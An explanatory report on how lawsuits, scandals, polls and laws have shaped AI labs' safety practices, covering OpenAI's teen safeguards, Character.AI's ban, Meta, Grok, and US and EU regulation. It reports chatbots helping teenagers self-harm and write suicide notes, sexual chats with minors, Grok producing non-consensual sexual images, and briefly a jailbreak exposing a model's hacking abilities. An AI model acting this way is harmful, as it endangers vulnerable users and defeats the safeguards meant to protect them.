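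Records from Anthropic's rivals would be better evidence if they showed that candidates named a practice when declining offers, and that the company adopted it soon afterwards for that reason. Another test is whether abandoning a practice makes hiring harder for Anthropic and gives its rivals an opening, as it should if recruits care about the practice. Despite that risk, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause, and its main rivals retreated from theirs too, so any influence recruits had wasn't enough to protect the most demanding promise.

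### Bad publicity as an argument inside companies

*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that distrust influences decisions inside companies. It draws on interviews with 16 people from 13 companies, in industries such as finance, healthcare and entertainment, about what had led their employers to put more effort into responsible AI. In the paper, that term mainly means work on fairness, ethics and bias, so the findings may not apply to a frontier lab's tests for catastrophic risks.

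All 16 said that fear of bad press was a major motive. Six said it was useful to keep a list of other companies' public failures, and one called pointing to these "the most effective thing". Some used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm. An employee who wants more time to test a product can use such a list to show a manager what happened to a company that thought it had everything under control.

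Public awareness also makes legal threats more persuasive. One participant said that the more press coverage a problem gets, the more likely someone is to sue, and that even a weak lawsuit could expose embarrassing documents. Seven participants said that bad publicity about companies that had mistreated or dismissed their responsible AI teams had given other companies a reason to set themselves apart.

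Employees sometimes win resources with these arguments. One participant's team persuaded product teams to postpone a launch by a fixed number of weeks to work on fairness problems. The product teams accepted this more readily because they knew when the delay would end, but it was hard to get them to use the time well.

Fear of bad press can also make a company secretive. One participant's employer was working on responsible AI but was too scared to talk about it or do anything visible, in case journalists found fault with it. Others described pressure to look responsible without doing much. Ten of the 16 participants said that responsible AI came second to a product's usefulness and the company's finances. One said that when generative AI became popular, more colleagues saw the importance of responsible AI, but the business side gained even more momentum.

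The study is better evidence of how these arguments work than of how often they succeed. The researchers looked for past successes and found participants partly through their own contacts, and two of the researchers worked for a company in the field. None of the participants mentioned collective action such as the Google protest. They described persuading managers one at a time, which outsiders would rarely notice.

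### Staff convictions and public opinion

Wang and colleagues' participants relayed public distrust to their managers, but most of them probably wanted the safeguards anyway. Nine said that people do this work because they are "good" or think it is right. Distrust can still change the outcome, because the same employee might have lost the argument without a scandal to cite.

The 2018 letter from Google's employees rested on a moral objection to war, but it also warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to recruit when the company was already struggling to keep the public's trust. OpenAI's staff had a more personal interest in their exit agreements. The recruits in Amodei's account choose an employer by their own standards, and nothing in it suggests that those standards came from public opinion.

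Employees can be quite cut off from what outsiders think. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and already had doubts before leaving. Hundreds of conversations with people outside the company, including journalists and employees of other labs, strengthened those doubts more than Zarkesh had expected. "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left", Zarkesh wrote.

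Distrust also spreads from staff to the public. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon's resignation came up when the television journalist Anderson Cooper interviewed Amodei in September 2026. When employees and the public both distrust a lab, the distrust may therefore have started with the employees.

Lab employees and the public also worry about different things. Google's staff organised against military uses of AI, whereas Americans' most common fear about AI is losing jobs. A lab that gives in to its researchers may leave most of the public's complaints unaddressed.

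## What lawsuits and scandals over harm to users have changed

Lawsuits and scandals over harm to users have produced some of the clearest changes to AI products, sometimes within days. But outside testers found that several of the new safeguards often failed. Nearly all the new safeguards protect individual users, and few would make a large-scale catastrophe less likely.

### What a named victim adds to distrust

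A company can ignore a poll showing widespread distrust because nobody in particular expects an answer, but if it ignores a bereaved family's lawsuit, the court will rule against it.

In early August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published tests in which its researchers posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT gave them advice on harming themselves and hiding eating disorders, and helped them write suicide notes. KIRO 7's *Tech Talk* reports that a radio newsroom confirmed some of the findings in its own tests. OpenAI didn't directly address the findings but said its work was ongoing, according to Value The Markets' *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens*. On August 26 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, and the company promised parental controls the same day.

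The two responses came only weeks apart, so OpenAI may already have been preparing the controls when it gave its first, vaguer answer. Still, OpenAI gave only the family a specific promise, although the researchers had described much the same danger.

Lawsuits also give labs a financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $30 million a year and prevents injuries to eight users, each of whom could win $5 million in court. The safeguard pays for itself only if at least six of them would have sued and won. If fewer would have, a lab that cared only about money would leave it out. Public distrust could raise the number if it makes lawyers more willing to take such cases and jurors more likely to believe the victims, but it changes the lab's decision only if it raises the number from below six to six or more.

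### Dates of the main changes

| Company | Trigger | Change | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Raine suit, Aug 26, 2025 | Parental controls, Sept 29, 2025 | 34 |
| OpenAI | Raine suit | Age prediction, Jan 20, 2026 | 147 |
| OpenAI | Raine suit | ChatGPT for Teens, Aug 18, 2026 | 357 |
| Character.AI | Setzer suit, Oct 2024 | Limits on sexual chat with minors | 0 |
| Character.AI | Setzer suit | Ban on open-ended chat for minors, announced Oct 29, 2025 | about 370 |
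| Meta | Reuters report, Aug 14, 2025 | Interim safeguards for teenagers, Aug 29, 2025 | 15 |
| xAI | British investigation, Jan 12, 2026 | Limits on sexualised images of real people, Jan 14, 2026 | 2 |

The shortest gaps between a lawsuit or scandal and a company's response are the least informative. Character.AI could hardly have designed new limits in a day, so it must have begun work on them before the family sued. xAI's gap would be longer if measured from the first complaints about the images, which had been spreading for weeks.

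### OpenAI after the Raine suit

The Raines allege that ChatGPT advised their son on how to kill himself. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed the chatbot to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day of the suit. The company wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update, but was speaking sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". It also admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent. This admission is credible because it could help the people suing OpenAI.

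A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described the work as "already underway" and said the company had started on tools for families earlier in the year. If so, the suit probably affected when the controls arrived more than whether they did. But OpenAI had a reason to say this, since a company that adds a safeguard only after a death looks negligent. Olson (2025), a Bloomberg columnist, noted that Altman announced age estimation hours before a congressional hearing that September. She wrote that tech companies habitually add safeguards only after users have been harmed.

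The parental controls let parents link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as voice and memory. OpenAI also began alerting parents if its reviewers saw signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) said the controls were meant to help families and credited experts, advocacy groups and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) connected the launch to the Raine suit and mounting pressure on the company.

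OpenAI added age prediction in January 2026. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed, the times of day its owner is active and the age the owner gave. Adults it wrongly classifies as under 18 can prove their age with a selfie. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system protects young people and lets the company "treat adults like adults".

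The second purpose had commercial value, because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would produce erotic content. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, which would give them the adult version. OpenAI's mental health advisers unanimously opposed adult mode. The company later delayed it, but said this was to focus on other products.

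OpenAI kept adding safeguards long after coverage of the suit had peaked. In May 2026 it launched Trusted Contact, which lets adults name someone the company may alert in a crisis (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). It had suggested the idea on the day of the suit. In August it added ChatGPT for Teens, a set of study tools and stricter settings. These are lasting product changes, but they don't address the lawyers' complaint that OpenAI launches models too quickly. The closest thing to a new internal process was a promise to publish results of tests for under-18s alongside its models. Torney and Radesky welcomed that promise in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*.

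### Tests of ChatGPT's safeguards

The best outside evidence comes from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for families. Its criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility, because it had advised OpenAI on the parental controls and one of its directors called them "a good starting point" in OpenAI's announcement.

In October 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT's guardrails had improved but still rated it "High Risk" for teenagers. Consumer Reports explained that a teenager could easily avoid the controls by opening a second account with another email address or using ChatGPT without logging in.

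Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* compared ChatGPT's answers to more than 4,000 prompts, about half sent before ChatGPT for Teens launched and half after. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts warranted a referral to a crisis resource. The share of answers to those prompts that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share offering any hotline, professional or medical resource fell from 77% to 74%. ChatGPT did encourage users to involve a trusted adult more often, in 94% of answers, up from 87%.

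The parental alerts did worse. Testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some test accounts had been linked for longer. The testers received alerts only for accounts they had used for weeks of sensitive conversations.

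ChatGPT's age prediction also failed in testing. Over seven days, testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds sent about 1,000 prompts that mentioned things like locker combinations and middle school homework. ChatGPT never switched to the teenage settings, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

ChatGPT consistently refused sexual and romantic roleplay when testers asked for it openly, and the clinical reviewers judged much of its advice in crises to be sound. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the teenage settings may not have caused the drop in hotline referrals. This doesn't affect the findings on missing alerts and failed age prediction, which don't depend on a comparison with the earlier round. Common Sense Media rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" and asked OpenAI to stop marketing it.

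### Character.AI's ban and bankruptcy

Character.AI, a startup whose users chat with AI characters, made the costliest change of the four companies, though it is not a frontier lab. In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide after forming sexual relationships with its chatbots, sued the company for wrongful death. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reported that the company announced limits on sexual conversations with minors on the day of the suit.

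A year later, Character.AI went much further. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the company would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18 by November 25, which meant withdrawing its main product from a whole group of customers. Until then, it limited minors to two hours a day and lowered the limit as the date approached.

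Character.AI attributed its ban on open-ended chats for under-18s to feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) cites pressure from lawmakers, some of whom were then writing rules for companion chatbots, and "a raft of lawsuits". The ban came a year after the first suit, so no single case can explain it. The growing number of suits is a more likely cause.

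The ban took effect on November 25, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, but it is unclear whether it has kept minors out. Character.AI planned to identify them with its own software and outside age-checking tools, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported early questions about that plan.

Age checks were still unfinished when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Two days later, dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They hadn't yet objected to a sale but reserved the right to do so. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) shows that the court approved rules for the auction on November 4.

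Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had over $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. It is uncertain how much the lawsuits or the loss of its teenage users contributed. Bankruptcy weakens the threat of lawsuits because it pauses most private suits, and families who win damages usually have to wait until secured lenders have been paid. A company close to collapse therefore has little financial reason to prevent another injury. The attorneys general could still use the sale to press for safeguards, because a buyer would want to avoid a fight with them.

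### Meta's leaked chatbot rules

Meta's scandal began on August 14, 2025, when Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed that the company's internal standards allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that letting users post troubling material is different from producing it. American law largely protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, but a company has a weaker claim to that protection when its own model writes the words.

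Fifteen days later, Meta said it was training its systems not to flirt with minors or discuss self-harm or suicide with them, and was limiting teenagers' access to some AI characters. The company said these steps were temporary while it developed longer-term measures (Reuters, 2025). A spokesperson also admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate (The Decoder, *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*, 2025).

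Meta had received warnings before. *Letter to Meta on AI chatbots* (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2025) cites one that Markey sent to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in September 2023. That was 702 days before the new safeguards. Markey's open letter evidently had less effect than the publication of Meta's own rules, which the company could neither deny nor blame on a faulty model.

Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and reported in November that they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions in young people. The improvement suggests that Meta kept part of its promise, though Common Sense Media did not test whether the flirting had stopped.

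### xAI and images of real people

In the weeks around New Year 2026, people used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. At first, xAI only partly restricted image generation. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12, and California announced its own on January 14. Later that day, X, the social network that has Grok built in, said it had blocked Grok from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that this applied to all users, including paying ones.

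The passages of the announcement quoted in Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* describe technical measures and give no motive, but the scope of the limits suggests that the company was responding mainly to the law. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reported that Grok would stop generating images of real people undressed "where it is illegal". A company worried mainly about the victims or its reputation would have had little reason to restrict only illegal images. Simmons & Simmons, a law firm, attributed the change to both Ofcom's activity and the public outcry.

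Regulators welcomed the change but did not accept that it had solved the problem. Ofcom (2026) kept its investigation open, and DW reported that the European Commission would assess whether the measures protected people. Two weeks later, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok had weak guardrails, often produced sexual material and did a poor job of identifying minors. The assessment covered Grok's safety for teenagers broadly, so it doesn't show how often the new block on images of real people failed.

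### The states sue OpenAI

By 2026 OpenAI faced lawsuits from state governments as well as individual families. Florida sued in June, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively advertised ChatGPT as safe. The states say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped with or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

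The states borrowed their approach from cases against social media companies. In August, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A company that has to pay for a safeguard would rather its rivals did too, so one settlement can put pressure on a whole industry.

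OpenAI answered the suits by citing its "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It was defending itself with safeguards it had added after an earlier lawsuit. This gives a lab a reason to launch safeguards even if they work badly, but exaggerating what they do is risky, because an attorney general could cite advertised alerts that often fail to arrive as another example of deception. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represents many of the families suing OpenAI, argued that the company couldn't be held to its word if it policed itself (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*).

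The suits also extend beyond harm to users. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) highlighted the states' claims about AI agents that hack other systems. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Iowa brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. The states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as further evidence of a false appearance of safety.

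This is the most direct link so far between harm to users and the practices that matter for catastrophic risk. If a court treats a broken safety pledge as deceptive advertising, a voluntary commitment becomes partly enforceable. A cautious lawyer might then advise a lab to make fewer or vaguer pledges. The claims are still only allegations, and the harms the states emphasise are mostly physical injuries to users.

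### How much of the pressure came from distrust

Specific cases of harm to users and the threat of liability explain the timing of these changes better than public opinion does. OpenAI announced its parental controls, Meta its interim safeguards and Character.AI its ban between late August and late October 2025. In Laughlin's polling, trust in AI brands rose until that October, and the cases of harm may have contributed to its later fall.

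Common Sense Media's November tests found progress on suicide and self-harm in all four chatbots, including Claude and Gemini, which weren't at the centre of these scandals. Their makers may have wanted to avoid similar suits, or may simply have improved their models. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) found that OpenAI and Meta, despite their scandals, did no better than other companies at blocking young children. In 1,050 experiments with five chatbots in December 2025 and January 2026, none of the chatbots blocked users who appeared to be under 13, even though the companies' own policies barred or restricted them. When users stated their age or school grade, the chatbots estimated their age with 93–99% accuracy. The researchers finished collecting data in the month that OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, so their results mostly describe ChatGPT without it.

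Public distrust could still affect AI labs indirectly, by making journalists, attorneys general and juries more willing to act. The evidence is best for journalists and lawyers. KIRO's newsroom checked the tests of ChatGPT before the Raines sued, and one corporate employee told Wang and colleagues that press coverage of a problem makes lawsuits more likely. Neither example shows that journalists or lawyers were responding to distrust of AI in particular, since a child's death would attract attention in any industry.

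Attorneys general have political reasons to respond to voters. Child safety was one of the few areas where Anthropic's survey found majority support for government action, and Iowa's attorney general accused OpenAI of "hurting kids". But *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) points out that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, while polls show that Democrats have become the more distrustful party. That pattern fits concern for children and the success of the Meta cases better than it fits general distrust of AI.

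The claim about juries has the least support. All four companies changed their products after a suit, a news report or an investigation, without waiting for a verdict. Their lawyers may have feared that distrustful jurors would award large damages, but a sympathetic family and embarrassing chat logs would have been enough to worry them even without that distrust.

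## How distrust reaches labs through elections and laws

Public opinion has helped pass AI laws and has stopped Congress from blocking them. But the American laws on frontier models mostly require labs to publish or report things the leading ones were already doing, and none forces a lab to delay a model.

Four things must happen for distrust to change a lab's practice through elections and laws. People who tell pollsters that they distrust AI companies must care enough for it to affect their votes. Legislators must notice and write a bill. The bill must become law with its demanding parts intact. Labs must then comply, which usually requires somebody to check. The process has mostly failed at the first step, where people are concerned but not enough to affect their votes, or at the third, where a governor or president can refuse to sign.

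### What political science predicts

The sociologist Paul Burstein pooled earlier research in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003). Opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases where scholars had measured its impact, and the effect was large enough to matter in at least a third. The effect was stronger on issues people cared about. In *Why Estimates of the Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy Are Too High* (2006), Burstein argued that such figures are too high because scholars can study only the issues that pollsters ask about, which tend to be prominent already.

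Gilens and Page were more pessimistic in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They examined 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and found that average citizens had almost no influence of their own once the analysis accounted for what affluent people and interest groups wanted. Even when about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

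The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers an explanation in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians relied on managers' expertise and left much of the work to informal groups in which business was well represented. Managers usually got the rules they wanted. When an issue becomes prominent, expertise counts for less, because a politician who sides with business can lose votes.

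Rules for testing frontier models suit this kind of quiet politics well because they are technical, few voters follow them, and the labs have most of the relevant knowledge. Child safety is much easier to campaign on. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* describes a week in August 2026 when the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously advanced the Kids Online Safety Act and passed a bill on chatbots and children. A broader AI framework stalled in the same committee over disagreements with Senator Maria Cantwell and Anthropic.

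### Four fights over AI laws

California's SB 1047 was the strictest of the American bills. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

Support for the bill in polls depended mostly on how the pollster described it. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran three polls in summer 2024 and found that between 59% and 70% of Californians supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support. The legislature passed it comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size and might give the public "a false sense of security". Supporters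 had cited the polls, but many respondents had probably not heard of the bill before being asked about it, so Newsom had little reason to fear that voters would punish him for a veto.

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured transparency. SB 53, by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, took that approach and dropped the compulsory audits. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and his announcement said it "builds public trust". Distrust was therefore a stated reason for the law, but the experts' report better explains its contents.

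Public support may have helped New York's RAISE Act become law, but it didn't preserve the provision that could have stopped a model's release. Supporters cited a poll in which 84% of residents backed the act. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

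Public opinion had its clearest influence on a vote that preserved states' power to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. Forty attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and child safety groups objected. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies found that voters opposed the idea by about three to one. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, negotiated a compromise and then abandoned it, warning that technology companies could "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

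This fits Culpepper's argument, since the industry lost once parents and governors were paying attention. Opponents also had an easier task than passing a law, because they only had to preserve the existing rules. Another attempt to block state laws failed in December, and President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The Democrats' victory in November 2026 upended Republican plans to try again in Congress, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026).

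At least some polls showed majority support for each of the four causes, so the level of support doesn't explain why their outcomes differed. How much each bill required of the labs explains more of the difference.

### What the laws require that labs did not already do

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so any changes companies have made because of it so far are preparation. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

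| Duty | Law | Leading labs' earlier practice | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | SB 53, RAISE | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others already had one | The lab must follow it and explain major changes |
| Publish a safety report for each new model | SB 53, RAISE | Usual, but sometimes late or missing | A deadline, the day of release |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities | SB 53, RAISE, EU | The lab decided what to disclose | Normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
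| Report on risks from models used inside the company | SB 53 | Little regular reporting to the state | Confidential summaries, normally every three months |
| Protect staff who raise concerns | SB 53 | Company policies of varying strength | Legal protection and an anonymous channel |
| Test for severe risks and reduce them | EU | Usual, by the lab's own standards | A regulator can check the work |
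| Protect model weights from theft | EU | Promised in 2023, with little public evidence | A regulator can demand evidence |
| Summarise the training data | EU | Mostly secret | A public summary |

The newest duties concern information that labs used to keep to themselves. One is to report on models used only by a lab's own staff, which a lab might otherwise not do because no customer would notice a missing report. OpenAI, for example, had used a model widely inside the company before outside testers had finished testing it. The protection for staff would have been useful in 2024, when OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' shares at risk.

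A lab can loosen its duty to follow a published framework, because it writes the framework and can change it. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause. The law required the company to publish and justify major changes, but not to keep the pledge.

SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. A theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so if criminals stole a lab's most dangerous model, that clause would not require the lab to tell the state until somebody was hurt.

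Laws of this kind probably matter most to labs that had done the least voluntarily. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* treated xAI's Grok 4.5 as a test of SB 53's rule requiring a safety report by the day of release, and argued that if this case couldn't trigger enforcement, it was hard to imagine one that would. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in within an hour.

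European fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. The Commission can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. These powers could force a lab to delay or withhold a model, which is the top step of the scale. The powers are a few months old, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

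The Californian and European rules have already led to at least one new policy document, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but the document doesn't show whether the company's engineers test anything differently.

Recent distrust can't have prompted the EU's AI Act, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Lawmakers did add the rules on general-purpose models later. The act's stated aim is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, so European officials were partly trying to create trust in a technology they wanted people to use.

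### The White House starts vetting models

The US government's most forceful action against a lab had no visible connection to public opinion. In June 2026, Amazon told officials about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could expose the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) cites sources who said Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline entirely. No customer, employee or court had forced a lab to do anything as drastic, and the government did it without a new AI safety law.

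The administration changed its position quickly. In July 2025, Trump called AI "a beautiful baby" and warned against "foolish rules". By May 2026, The New York Times was reporting plans for a formal review of new models before release, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump*. In July 2026, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had received government approval before wide release.

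Both companies had already agreed in 2024 to let a federal institute test their models, but a lab now had reason to fear releasing a model without the government's approval. National security is the most likely explanation for this change, because the June action concerned hacking. Republicans were also less distrustful of AI than Democrats, so Trump had little to gain among Republican voters by restraining the labs.

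In August the White House finalised a framework for this vetting but did not publish it. According to details Transformer pieced together, participation is officially voluntary, and the framework covers models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" without clearly defining either term. It exempts models whose weights are public, though officials were soon reported to be reconsidering this.

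The government's approach to internal use could make labs less safe. It encourages companies to submit a model only when it is nearly ready for the public, and employees can't use the model once it has been submitted. John Schulman, an AI researcher, pointed out that a company could respond by running earlier, less safe versions internally.

Secrecy also makes the framework nearly useless for restoring trust, because the public can't tell what tests a model had to pass or whether any model has failed. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that groups from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the document, warning that a lack of accountability would probably "lead to a loss of public trust". It also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British safety institute, which raised fears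 in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models. US vetting may therefore replace some of the British testing that labs undergo voluntarily.

### Did AI move votes in the midterms?

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) tracked 47 local measures on data centres in November 2026. The side favouring restrictions won 46 of them, with a median of about 77% of the vote. It is much less clear whether AI affected the races for Congress, because poll results differed widely.

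| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | Were AI and data centres a factor in your vote for Congress? | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |
| AP Voter Poll | How important were AI data centres? | About 25% called them crucial |
| TrueDot.ai, paid for by OpenAI | What was the most important issue in your vote? | 3% named data centres |
| Cygnal, a Republican firm | What drove your vote? | 1% named AI |

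Question wording explains part of the gap, as an experiment in the TrueDot poll shows. The pollster randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two groups. It asked one group how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other group whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of this second group, 33% reported an influence. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the random split makes this a fair test of wording regardless of who paid for it.

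NBC's 56% is also well below its results for some other issues. Lundry notes that 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor and 89% said the same of the cost of living. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

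Some commentators thought AI had a large effect on the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, said anger over data centres contributed to Democratic victories. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every sitting member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were boosters. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans in Congress were much friendlier to data centres than Democrats, so many boosters would lose in a bad election for Republicans even if no voter cared about AI.

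The election results are better evidence that politicians respond to anger they expect. In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused approvals of data centres until the state had audited the projects. He still lost to a Democrat who promised to halt new approvals. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that opponents of data centres also won governorships in Ohio and Georgia. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, interpreted Abbott and Pennsylvania's governor growing more sceptical of data centres as a sign of public resistance, though he hadn't seen their private polling.

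But the anger was mostly about electricity bills and local control, which have little to do with how a lab tests its models. Voters also seem keener to stop something concrete than to impose procedures. In Lundry's count, the restrictive side averaged 79% in votes on specific projects but 51% on five process rules that didn't mention data centres. Safety laws for labs consist almost entirely of procedures, such as audits, reports and deadlines.

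Restrictions on data centres could still affect the labs. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data centre capacity. With less computing power, labs might develop more capable models more slowly. They might also cut safety research, for which OpenAI's Superalignment team was already short of chips in 2024.

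### Broad support and no federal law

Americans want more AI regulation than they have. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards and 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. When given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

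A day before the release of a poll showing that most Americans back AI safety measures, Trump announced that AI executives had agreed to police themselves. The agreement included outside safety assessments and took the place of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). No federal statute yet requires a frontier lab to meet an independent safety standard.

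The lack of a law isn't surprising by historical standards. In Gilens and Page's data, the government adopted slightly less than half of popular proposals within four years. Supporters of safety standards can also have other priorities. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 69% agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China, and the pollsters didn't ask them to choose between that and safety.

Legislators can easily postpone meeting the demand for AI regulation because the issue drives few votes. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Cygnal's respondents ranked AI last among the issues that drove their votes, yet placed AI companies beside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on. The question assumed that there should be a crackdown, so the answers probably overstate support for one. Still,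 they suggest that a legislator would please many voters by regulating AI but lose few by doing nothing.

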